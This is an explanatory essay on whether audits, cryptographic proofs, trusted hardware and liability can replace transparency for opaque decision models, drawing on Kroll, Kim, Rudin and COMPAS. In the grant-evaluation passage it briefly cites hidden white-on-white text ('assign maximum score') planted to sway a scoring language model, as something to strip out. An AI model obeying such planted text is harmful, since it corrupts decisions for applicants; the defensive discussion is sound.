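# Can accountability replace transparency when nobody can read the model?

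## What makes a learned model opaque, and what accountability requires

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers fitted to data, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Lenders use learned models to score applicants for credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people can run them and record the output, but nobody, including the designers, can follow how the inputs led to it. Transparency here means a person's ability to see and understand that path from input to output.

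Opacity is a problem for accountability, which requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. If a bank does not understand how its own model reaches decisions, it is unclear how it could explain a refusal to the applicant or to a regulator. Some researchers and lawmakers think that audits, documentation, inspection and legal liability can make up for this lack of understanding. Others doubt it, and a few would keep unreadable models out of important decisions.

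### Parameters that nobody chose

The scorecard below is an example of a model that people can read. It is invented, but real credit scoring uses similar lines. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its models from bands of account age, debt ratio, late payments and accounts in good standing, and that the company cites ease of interpretation as a reason for keeping to a simple statistical method.

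| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| No late payments in two years | +30 |
| One or two late payments | +10 |
| Three or more late payments | −20 |
| Accounts more than five years old on average | +20 |
| Accounts two to five years old on average | +10 |
| Debts below 30% of credit limits | +25 |
| Debts from 30% to 60% of limits | +10 |
| Debts above 60% of limits | −15 |
| Four or more accounts in good standing | +10 |
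| More than three credit applications in six months | −10 |

The lender approves anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with one late payment, accounts three years old on average, debts at 70% of the limits and five accounts in good standing gets 10 + 10 − 15 + 10 = 15 points, so the lender refuses. If the debts had been below 30% of the limits, the total would have been 55 and the lender would have approved. Anyone holding the card can do this sum, find the line that lost the most points, and object if the late payment never happened. A statistician may well have fitted the points to past loans, which would make the card a learned model too, but one small and simple enough to read.

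Now take a small neural network that sorts images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 dots, so the network has 784 inputs, one brightness value per dot. Behind them stand two layers of 1,000 units each, and then 10 outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called a bias, and passes the sum on if it is positive (otherwise it passes on zero). The outputs work the same way, except that they keep negative sums, and the highest output gives the answer. The weights and biases are the parameters, and counting them takes three lines:

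- First layer: 784 × 1,000 = 784,000 weights, plus 1,000 biases, makes 785,000.
- Second layer: 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, plus 1,000 biases, makes 1,001,000.
- Outputs: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 weights, plus 10 biases, makes 10,010.

The total is 1,796,010. By current standards this is tiny. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion.

No engineer picks any of these values. A training program begins with small random numbers in all 1,796,010 places. It runs a batch of images through the network, compares the outputs with the correct digits, and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the answers were. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

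new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *w* is a parameter, *L* the loss and *η* a small step size. The update is repeated with a new batch of images for thousands of rounds. People choose the images, the number of layers, the definition of the loss, the step size and when to stop. The training process sets the final parameter values, which depend partly on chance. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that the same network, trained on the same data with the same procedure, can behave differently if the images arrive in another order. They cite a tumour-detection model whose performance varied surprisingly because of image order alone.

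If the owner printed the whole network at 500 numbers a page, it would fill about 3,600 pages and nothing in it would be hidden. Page 2,000 might show −0.0173 as the weight from unit 640 in the first layer to unit 215 in the second. That number has an exact place in the calculation, but nobody could say what it means outside it. A reader doing one multiplication a second would need about 500 hours to work through a single image, and would get the right digit without knowing why it was a 9 and not a 4.

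### Secrecy, skill and scale

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for two different things: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that is proprietary. Jenna Burrell had made a finer distinction in 2016 between three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, the public's lack of technical skill, and the mismatch between the mathematics of a large learned model and human reasoning. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends her distinction from the model to the whole process around it.

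A model can be opaque because a company keeps it secret, and an order to disclose can end that kind of opacity. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, fought for years to limit what it had to reveal about nH Predict, a system at the centre of a dispute over the insurer's refusals to cover nursing and rehabilitation. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over internal documents, including policies, staff training materials, employee performance records, and papers on how its internal AI review board operated. A lawyer can read such documents, which can show how a company used a system and what it told its staff.

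Lack of skill can also be overcome, by hiring an expert. Most people could not read the scorecard above if it came as computer code, but a programmer could put it back into plain words within minutes. Even a programmer could not explain the digit network, because its opacity comes from its scale, which a court order cannot change. Secrecy and scale often occur together, as Cobbe and colleagues note, so an applicant can win a long fight over trade secrets and receive 3,600 pages of decimals that nobody can interpret.

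They also describe "unwitting opacity," in which the people who build and run a system never thought to record what they did. A regulator who asks why a company chose one set of training data over another may find that no record exists. Understanding the parameters perfectly would not help, since the parameters don't record who chose the data or why.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to the idea that some systems are inscrutable by nature. Kroll argues that somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose and must have had grounds for that belief. Outsiders can examine those grounds, along with the design goals, inputs and results. If there were no good grounds, the decision was malpractice on this argument. This is a strong reply to an owner who claims to be helpless, but it does not make the model's weights any more readable. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms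 of learning technologies are generally hard to understand, but claims that other kinds of understanding matter more, which may be true only for some purposes.

### What it would take to understand the network

Lipton breaks transparency into three properties that a model can have separately. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third property, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure and requires that people understand it well enough to prove things about the result it will reach.

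A person can work through the scorecard in under a minute but would need 500 hours per image for the network, so only the scorecard is simulatable. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. Lipton warns that a rule list or decision tree can grow until it is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability can fail even when the arithmetic is easy. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a three-level decision tree that classifies images of digits by checking individual dots, with a reported accuracy of 50%. The tree is easy to follow from top to bottom, but it is not clear why those particular dots should matter. The large network has the same problem on a larger scale. Each input is the brightness of a dot, and the ten outputs also have known meanings, but the 2,000 units in between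 have no labels. Experiments are needed to determine whether researchers can work out such labels afterwards. Readable weights also need careful interpretation. In one of Lipton's examples, a simple model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Mathematicians can prove that the training procedure for a linear model will arrive at one best solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no comparable guarantee, and that nobody could promise in advance that its methods would work on a new problem. A programmer can explain every line of the digit network's short training code. That is a kind of openness, but it does not let anyone foresee the 1,796,010 values the code will produce.

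So a network with millions of parameters is not simulatable, and it is decomposable only at its input and output. People know the steps of the procedure that produces it but cannot derive the results. The network can still have a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes the common methods as approximations to the black-box model and reports the criticism that they merely rationalise. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output.

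Lipton observes that human beings have none of the three properties either. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that made the decision. Courts and parliaments still hold people to account without being able to inspect their brains.

### What accountability asks for

Much of the literature on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The article defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a parliament. Consequences range from fines to public embarrassment,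 and they need only be possible. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also includes enforcement and redress, and warns that accountability risks becoming purely rhetorical without them.

Publishing information does not satisfy the definition, because a published document may have no particular reader with the power to ask follow-up questions. Bovens therefore counts transparency only as a help to accountability. The definition also requires an explanation of conduct, which a lender can often give without understanding the model's weights. It can explain why it bought the model, how it tested it and what it did about complaints. The difficulty comes when the forum asks why a particular applicant was turned down, because the lender must then explain the decision itself, and the grounds for that decision are somewhere in the 3,600 pages.

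Only people and organisations can be the actor. Cooper and colleagues repeat the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Finding the right people is hard because one group may have gathered the data, another trained the model, and a third adapted it for a customer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that forums often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account.

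Suppose a hospital uses a purchased model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, and it misses a patient's tumour. Who must answer, who is to blame and who must pay are separate questions. The hospital must answer because it treated the patient, and the supplier may have to answer too. Blame requires more than a duty to answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability, a duty to justify and explain, from being a fitting target of resentment. The hospital might defeat blame with a justification, by showing that it was not at fault because it had tested the model properly on patients like this one. Or it might defeat blame with an excuse, by admitting that it should not have relied on the model but showing that it could not have known of the defect.

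Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and strict liability imposes that duty without proof of fault, so victims can be compensated even when nobody can establish who was to blame. Cooper and colleagues favour it where so many people are involved that blame is hard to assign, because those best placed to prevent the harm then pay for bad luck instead of the victim. They also describe how engineers could use the 94% accuracy figure to avoid answering for any error, by saying that they had promised six misses or false alarms in every hundred cases. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that blame and compensation require different information.

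### The jobs that transparency is meant to do

People who ask for transparency want different things from it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study of an AI recruitment tool in a municipality, distinguishes these demands by role. A candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores arose, and an auditor asks whether all candidates got equal treatment. Across credit, medicine, employment and the courts, people want transparency to serve six purposes.

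1. Find errors and discrimination. Someone reading a scorecard would notice a line that took off points for living in a certain district. Overall accuracy figures, as Lipton says of predictions of reoffending, offer little assurance about race.
2. Let people contest decisions. Lipton holds that an explanation is useful for this only if it makes claims that could turn out false, and if there is some way to change the decision when they do.
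3. Assign blame and compensation, which means tracing a harm to someone's faulty choice, or at least to someone who ought to pay.
4. Deter carelessness. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their conduct beforehand. There is a risk on the other side, which *Varieties of responsibility* raises about innovators: holding people responsible for product failures can make them less willing to learn about the defects.
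5. Give reasons that are owed. On some views a person is entitled to know the grounds of a decision even when the decision was correct and did no harm.
6. Predict behaviour in new situations, where past results may be a poor guide.

Lipton retells a medical case that bears on the first and last of these. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate in the records, where asthma patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have shown the same pattern. With a readable model, a doctor would see the line for asthma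 and object. A tester who could not read the model might still catch the fault by comparing the scores of two patients identical except for asthma, but only after thinking to check asthma.

An arrangement substitutes for transparency here if it does one of the six jobs without anybody understanding how the model turns inputs into outputs. An audit is a test of a system or its results against a stated standard by someone other than its builders. It would be a substitute for the first job if it reliably found discrimination by counting who got hired. Strict liability would be a substitute for the compensation half of the third job if victims got paid. A post-hoc explanation is in a different category because it is meant to supply the missing understanding, and it is useful only to the extent that it is faithful to the model. An arrangement that does one job well may not do another. For example,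 a patient who has been compensated may still not know why the model missed the tumour, and neither may the hospital that is about to use it on the next patient.

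## The case that checking procedures and results is enough

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), by a group of computer scientists and lawyers, gives the fullest argument for doing without readable models. It holds that an overseer can check decisions without seeing the program. The overseer needs evidence that the rule existed before the person applied and that the same rule decided everyone's case, and the owner can supply that evidence while keeping the rule secret. Philosophers have added that a good track record can justify reliance, since people already rely on drugs and on other people without understanding what goes on inside them.

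### What published code leaves open

Legal scholars had called for more transparency in automated decisions for twenty years, and the obvious way to provide it was to publish the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Kroll and colleagues reply that even experts are bad at predicting what a program will do by reading its code. They give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that much of the internet relied on. Anyone could read the code and the mistake was common, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to catch that kind of error missed it too. Source code is even less useful for understanding a learned model, because it shows the training method and not the rule that training produced.

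An outsider learns more by running the program, but only about the inputs tried. The digit network takes 784 brightness values. If each can have 256 levels, there are more than 10^1,888 possible images, and a tester who has tried a million of them still can't be certain how the network will classify the next, even if it differs from a tested image by a single dot. Cleverer methods have limits too. A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, especially if its designers planned for the proof, as Kroll and colleagues want them to.

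Even if the agency published a rule that everybody understood, an applicant could still wonder whether the agency had used it in her case. Officials in the United States, under pressure to add features or fix bugs, have similarly run updated software on voting machines instead of the version that testers had certified.

Publication also has drawbacks. Tax cheats who know which entries trigger an audit will change those entries. A lender's formula may be a trade secret, and the data behind a decision may include other people's finances. So Kroll and colleagues look for a way to answer the applicant's question without publishing anything sensitive.

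### How to prove that one rule decided every case

The first step is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner feeds a file and a long random number, the opening key, into a public scrambling function that returns a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, and not even the owner can feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same string. So the owner can publish the string today and reveal the file and key years later, and everyone can check that it is the same file.

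Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard wants to keep the points secret. The applicant with one late payment and debts at 70% of her limits scored 15, and the lender refused her. The procedure would go as follows.

1. In January, before any applications arrive, the lender computes a commitment *A* to the scorecard and prints it in a newspaper.
2. In March the woman applies. The lender computes a commitment *B* to the data it holds on her.
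3. The lender runs the scorecard, refuses her, and computes a commitment *C* to the refusal. It gives her the keys to *B* and *C*, so she can check that they contain her own data and her own result.
4. The lender supplies a proof that the three commitments belong together. Writing *R* for the rule, *x* for her data, *y* for the outcome and *k* for the keys, it proves that it knows values for which

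*A* = Com(*R*, *k*₁), *B* = Com(*x*, *k*₂), *C* = Com(*y*, *k*₃) and *R*(*x*) = *y*

5. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open *A*. The judge then reads the scorecard and checks it against the string from January.

The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend who can't tell them apart. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and you would have less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, he has very good reason to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about programs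 also rely on random challenges. Software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, and a lender whose equations didn't balance would almost certainly fail these challenges.

The applicant now knows that the lender fixed its rule in January, before it had heard of her, and that the rule produces a refusal when applied to her data. If the same *A* appears in everyone's proof, the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and they say explicitly that it does not make the rule a good one. A scorecard that took off 40 points for living in a certain district would pass every check above. A refusal based on a late payment that never happened would also pass, because *B* commits the lender to the data it used, whether or not the data were true.

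The method can prove a little more than consistency. If an overseer can write a test as a program, the lender can prove that its secret rule passes. For example, the lender could show that the score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been reversed.

Kroll and colleagues apply all this to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants up to 50,000 residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners risk reprisals from people who take the visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States. The department first announced wrong results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing the program would do little to show that a draw was fair. The program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run picks different winners, and an official could keep running it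 until a friend won. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its program and the applications in advance, and draw all its random numbers from one starting value that outsiders have helped to choose. They admit that it would still be hard to prove that the department did not add invented entries and give their places to people it favoured.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to the courts. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to surveillance actions that must stay secret from the suspect.

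A commitment to the digit network's 1,796,010 parameters is as short as a commitment to ten lines of a scorecard. So in principle the method works on rules that nobody can read, which makes it a serious candidate to replace transparency for some purposes. But the proof takes more computation as the model grows. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) judges that it still takes too much for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and proposes using hardware instead.

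Bicakci's setting is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Applicants who knew the scoring criteria would write for the model. But if outsiders can check nothing, a rejected applicant has only the agency's word that it used the model it declared. The design runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor with encrypted memory that even the computer's operator cannot read. It works like this:

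- When the agency adopts its policy, it signs and publishes digital fingerprints of the approved model, criteria, instructions and software.
- It fingerprints each proposal as submitted, then strips out hidden text (an applicant might have typed "assign maximum score" in white on white) and records anything suspicious.
- The processor fingerprints what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares this with the published list. This step is called remote attestation.
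- The model scores the proposal, and the sealed region signs the scores together with the fingerprints and the time.

A human panel then makes the funding decision. An auditor with the signed record can confirm that the approved model processed the proposal and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. Bicakci says the record is not evidence of fairness or scientific merit, since a poor model applied consistently would pass. The guarantee is also weaker than a mathematical proof because it depends on the chip maker's keys and on firmware without hidden flaws. An agency that keeps its own list of approved versions also has a conflict of interest. Bicakci presents a design but no measurements from a running system, although commercial services already run language models in such environments.

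### Trust in a tested record

Neither cryptography nor a sealed chip can show that the lender should have adopted its rule. Kroll argued in 2018 that a system's makers must have had grounds for thinking it fit for use, and an overseer needs to see those grounds. The article uses a distinction from logic to sort this evidence. Intensional understanding covers what a system is for and why its makers built it that way, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and consequences once the system is in use. Makers of safety-critical systems such as aircraft already write assurance cases, documents meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the system does what it should. An expert can judge such a document without reading the system's parameters.

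In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. Reviewers should reject this model even if the correlation is strong, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could exploit the pattern. Reviewers could spot the problem from the list of inputs alone. If the model had instead combined forty seemingly harmless inputs into an equivalent of clothing, the problem would be much harder to spot, and reviewers would have to rely on tests of results.

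Kroll also doubts that explaining each output would help much, because wrong outputs would come with explanations too, and people tend to believe machines. But Kroll concedes that design records generally do not reach the people who need them, and that hardly anyone had worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour by a system's owners. The lack of such a standard is a large gap in Kroll's argument, which treats bad systems as malpractice, because a court cannot find malpractice without a standard of practice.

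Medicine has such standards, and doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. He concludes that doctors should hold diagnostic models to the same standard.

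Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar position by a different argument. Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve them. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma list four things that could justify trust in an opaque process: formal checks on the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. They add that a trustworthy output is not enough for a doctor to decide what to do for the patient.

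The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk is a problem for this argument, because its record was good, but only on patients whom doctors had already treated aggressively. A drug regulator would want a trial in which the model decided who got urgent care. Such a trial could have exposed the fault, though some patients might have died. So the comparison with aspirin supports trusting models tested in the job they will do, and gives much less support to models tested only on old files. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas a company may retrain its model every month, and the people the model scores change too. Kroll proposes measuring the system after it goes into use, which helps if somebody acts on the measurements.

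### The comparison with human deciders

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), ask whether critics of opaque models apply a double standard, since the reasons people give for their decisions may not be the real ones. Juries usually give no reasons. On this view, people who demand to see a model's inner workings are holding it to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

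Judges and loan officers differ from models partly because people can question them. Their answers may be rationalisations, but the questioner can point out a fact the officer overlooked, and the officer can reconsider. An officer who gives a reason in public will also find it awkward to ignore that reason in the next case. With a credit model, none of this happens unless somebody sets up a procedure for it. Some philosophers go further and hold that a decision-maker owes reasons to anyone it refuses, however rarely it errs, and comparing error rates cannot answer that objection.

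Scale is another difference. Suppose one loan officer in twenty distrusts people who have recently moved house. An applicant who meets that officer can try another branch. If every branch uses a model that has learned the same bias, all applicants who have recently moved face it at every branch.

But repetition also makes the fault easier to find. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the date of the move. That test doesn't work on an officer who remembers the first interview. An article published by the London School of Economics (LSE) says computerised decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of officials because reviewers can examine a program's inner workings. This helps more with a scorecard than with the digit network. The comparison with humans shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a decision-maker. But a model's owner has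 more to prove than a single officer, because one undetected fault in a model does much more damage.

### Discrimination that shows only in the results

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, accepts much of what Kroll and colleagues say about the limits of published code but objects to their confidence in design. Discrimination often starts outside the program, so a check on the program can miss it.

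Kim's examples come from hiring. Suppose an employer trains a model on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate women. Even if the model never sees an applicant's sex and applies one rule to everybody, it may still pass over good candidates. Or the ratings may be accurate, but women do worse there because harassment is common or nobody mentors them. Kroll and colleagues suggest hiring some low-scoring candidates at random to see whether the model had underrated them. Kim answers that the same supervisors would rate these recruits in the same workplace, so their ratings could reinforce the bias. Another proposal requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but it has the same weakness if "leadership" is one of the measures of similarity and managers see leadership mainly in men.

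Kim concludes that someone has to look at who actually gets hired. She grants that an audit of results cannot reveal precisely how discrimination arose, but it can show that there is something to investigate, which a proof of procedural regularity cannot. Kroll's 2018 article gives an example from criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that courts use in bail decisions, and found a previously unobserved disparity. The score wrongly rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

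Auditors still need a standard to judge results by, and reasonable standards can conflict. Kim's illustration is a tool that predicts parole violations, where men violate parole more often than women. With invented numbers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People on parole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violate parole | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by the tool | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and violate parole | 350 | 140 |
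| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of violators the tool catches | 70% | 70% |
| Flagged, but do not violate parole | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-violators wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

The tool is equally accurate for both sexes by two measures, but on the third, it wrongly flags law-abiding men at four times the rate for law-abiding women. Because men and women offend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures. Somebody has to choose which one matters, and they cannot settle that by cryptography or counting.

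The two sides also disagree about the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white ones. The US Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed. Kroll and colleagues infer that the law may bar an employer from correcting bias it finds in a model after using it, so auditing cannot be the main safeguard. Kim thinks they misread the case. She argues that the city took promotions away from identifiable people who had spent months preparing under announced rules, whereas an employer who changes its hiring model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone in particular. She cites *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), in which a federal appeals court let a city adopt a new promotion exam even if it did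 so partly to get more racially balanced results. Kim's argument is stronger, at least for changes that apply only to future applicants.

They agree more on the other points than the exchange suggests. Kroll and colleagues say their tools for preventing discrimination are less robust than their tools for procedural regularity, and they want reviewers to keep examining fairness after the fact. Whether the audits that some laws now require find discrimination is a separate, empirical question.

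Somebody must also be able to carry out these checks. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, so only someone with all the records can see a pattern across thousands of applicants. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that Kim now wants to combine anti-discrimination law with broader regulatory systems for overseeing algorithms.

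## The case for using only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions rarely need a model that nobody can read. If a court or lender can get equally good predictions from a readable model, it should use that model, and then it doesn't need cryptographic proofs, design records or audits as substitutes for transparency. Her argument depends on the claims that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that readable models usually match opaque ones on the kind of data that courts and lenders have.

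### An explanation is a second model

Most explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin argues that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original for every possible loan applicant, the lender could just use the simpler model instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

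A copy of a model can match its outputs and still give a false account of how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record alone. Race is correlated with both in American data, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well with the rule "predict arrest if the person is Black," even though the first model doesn't use race.

This argument works best against imitations of a whole model. "If your debts had been $1,000 lower, we would have approved you" is about one decision, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin instead objects to such statements because several changes might each have won approval, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

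### Why many models fit the same data

Rudin's second claim is about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age, income or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between readable models and black boxes on FICO's data. A German credit bureau has since moved to a readable score.

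Part of the reason is that the future depends on things the data don't include. Take 100 defendants who each have a 51% chance of being arrested again, as far as anyone can tell from their files. A model that predicts arrest for all of them will be right about 51 times, and a model that predicts no arrest will be right about 49 times. The two models disagree about every defendant, but one gets only about two more right than the other. The recorded information also overlaps. People with many arrests tend to have many convictions, so a model can use either count and make nearly the same predictions.

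Researchers call the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people describe the same killing differently. If *ε* is the shortfall they will tolerate, the set contains every model *f* for which

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + *ε*

Rudin argues that a large and varied set of models that perform about equally well probably contains one that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that if several standard methods do about equally well on the same data, the set may be large and worth searching for a readable model. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues show that noisier data lead to larger sets, partly through the choices analysts make in training. They say that sets are often large in lending, health care and criminal justice.

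A large set of models probably includes one that people can read, but this isn't guaranteed, and finding it may take a lot of computing. There is also less reason to expect a readable model to do as well where outcomes are nearly certain. For example, a model that labels a clear picture of a 9 as a 4 has made an avoidable mistake, which a more complicated model might not make.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

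The best-known comparison involves COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the reoffending risk score that ProPublica examined. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret but has published a description. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), a questionnaire supplies 137 variables, including age, past crimes and how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The system combines these into subscales, such as history of violence and substance abuse. It then calculates a weighted sum of the subscales, the defendant's age and the age at first arrest, and converts this into a score from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population.

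Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that looks for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* set at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, which was about 31 people. The program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them could beat the best list so far. It can generally prove within about ten minutes that no other list built from the same conditions would score better on the training data. One of the lists it found was:

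1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% faced a new charge within two years. The researchers split the records into ten parts, fitted a list of rules to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The ten lists differed slightly in their age bands and number of rules. Their accuracy averaged 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of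 a new charge.

The gap amounts to three or four people in each test group of about 690, which is too small to declare a winner. Neither method is very accurate, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. The test also favoured the rules in two ways. The researchers fitted them to records from the county where they tested them, whereas experts had designed COMPAS from surveys and theory. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discarded information. But other researchers got similar results. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a model with only two inputs matched COMPAS.

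COMPAS, however, is a poor test case for models that are too complicated to read. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read the formula if Northpointe published it. Beating COMPAS therefore mainly shows that courts don't need to accept secret formulas. Random forests are a more relevant comparison because they combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complicated for a person to follow. Angelino and colleagues found that their rules were as accurate as random forests too.

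Short rules also reduce the chance of clerical errors. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three answers. A judge who can read the rules can also see what they leave out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

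Secrecy also makes it hard to establish basic facts about COMPAS. Its documentation describes a straight-line relationship between age and risk, but when Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted the scores against age, the lowest scores followed a bent line. Each extra year took about 0.056 points off the raw score before age 33, but only 0.021 after age 50. ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that race affected the scores even among people with similar records. That conclusion may therefore be wrong, but only the company could say for certain.

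### What a readable rule leaves open

The three rules wrongly flag Black defendants more often than white ones, as COMPAS does. Black defendants in the Broward records were younger on average and had more past offences (4.4 against 2.6), so rules based on age and record flag more of them. Among 19-year-olds with no record, the first rule flags men but not women. Anyone can see this and object to it, which is a large part of what Rudin wants from a readable model, though reading the rule doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

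Another problem is that the rules predict new charges, which are different from new crimes. If the police charge one group more readily for the same conduct, the rules will rate that group as riskier, and reading the rules won't reveal this.

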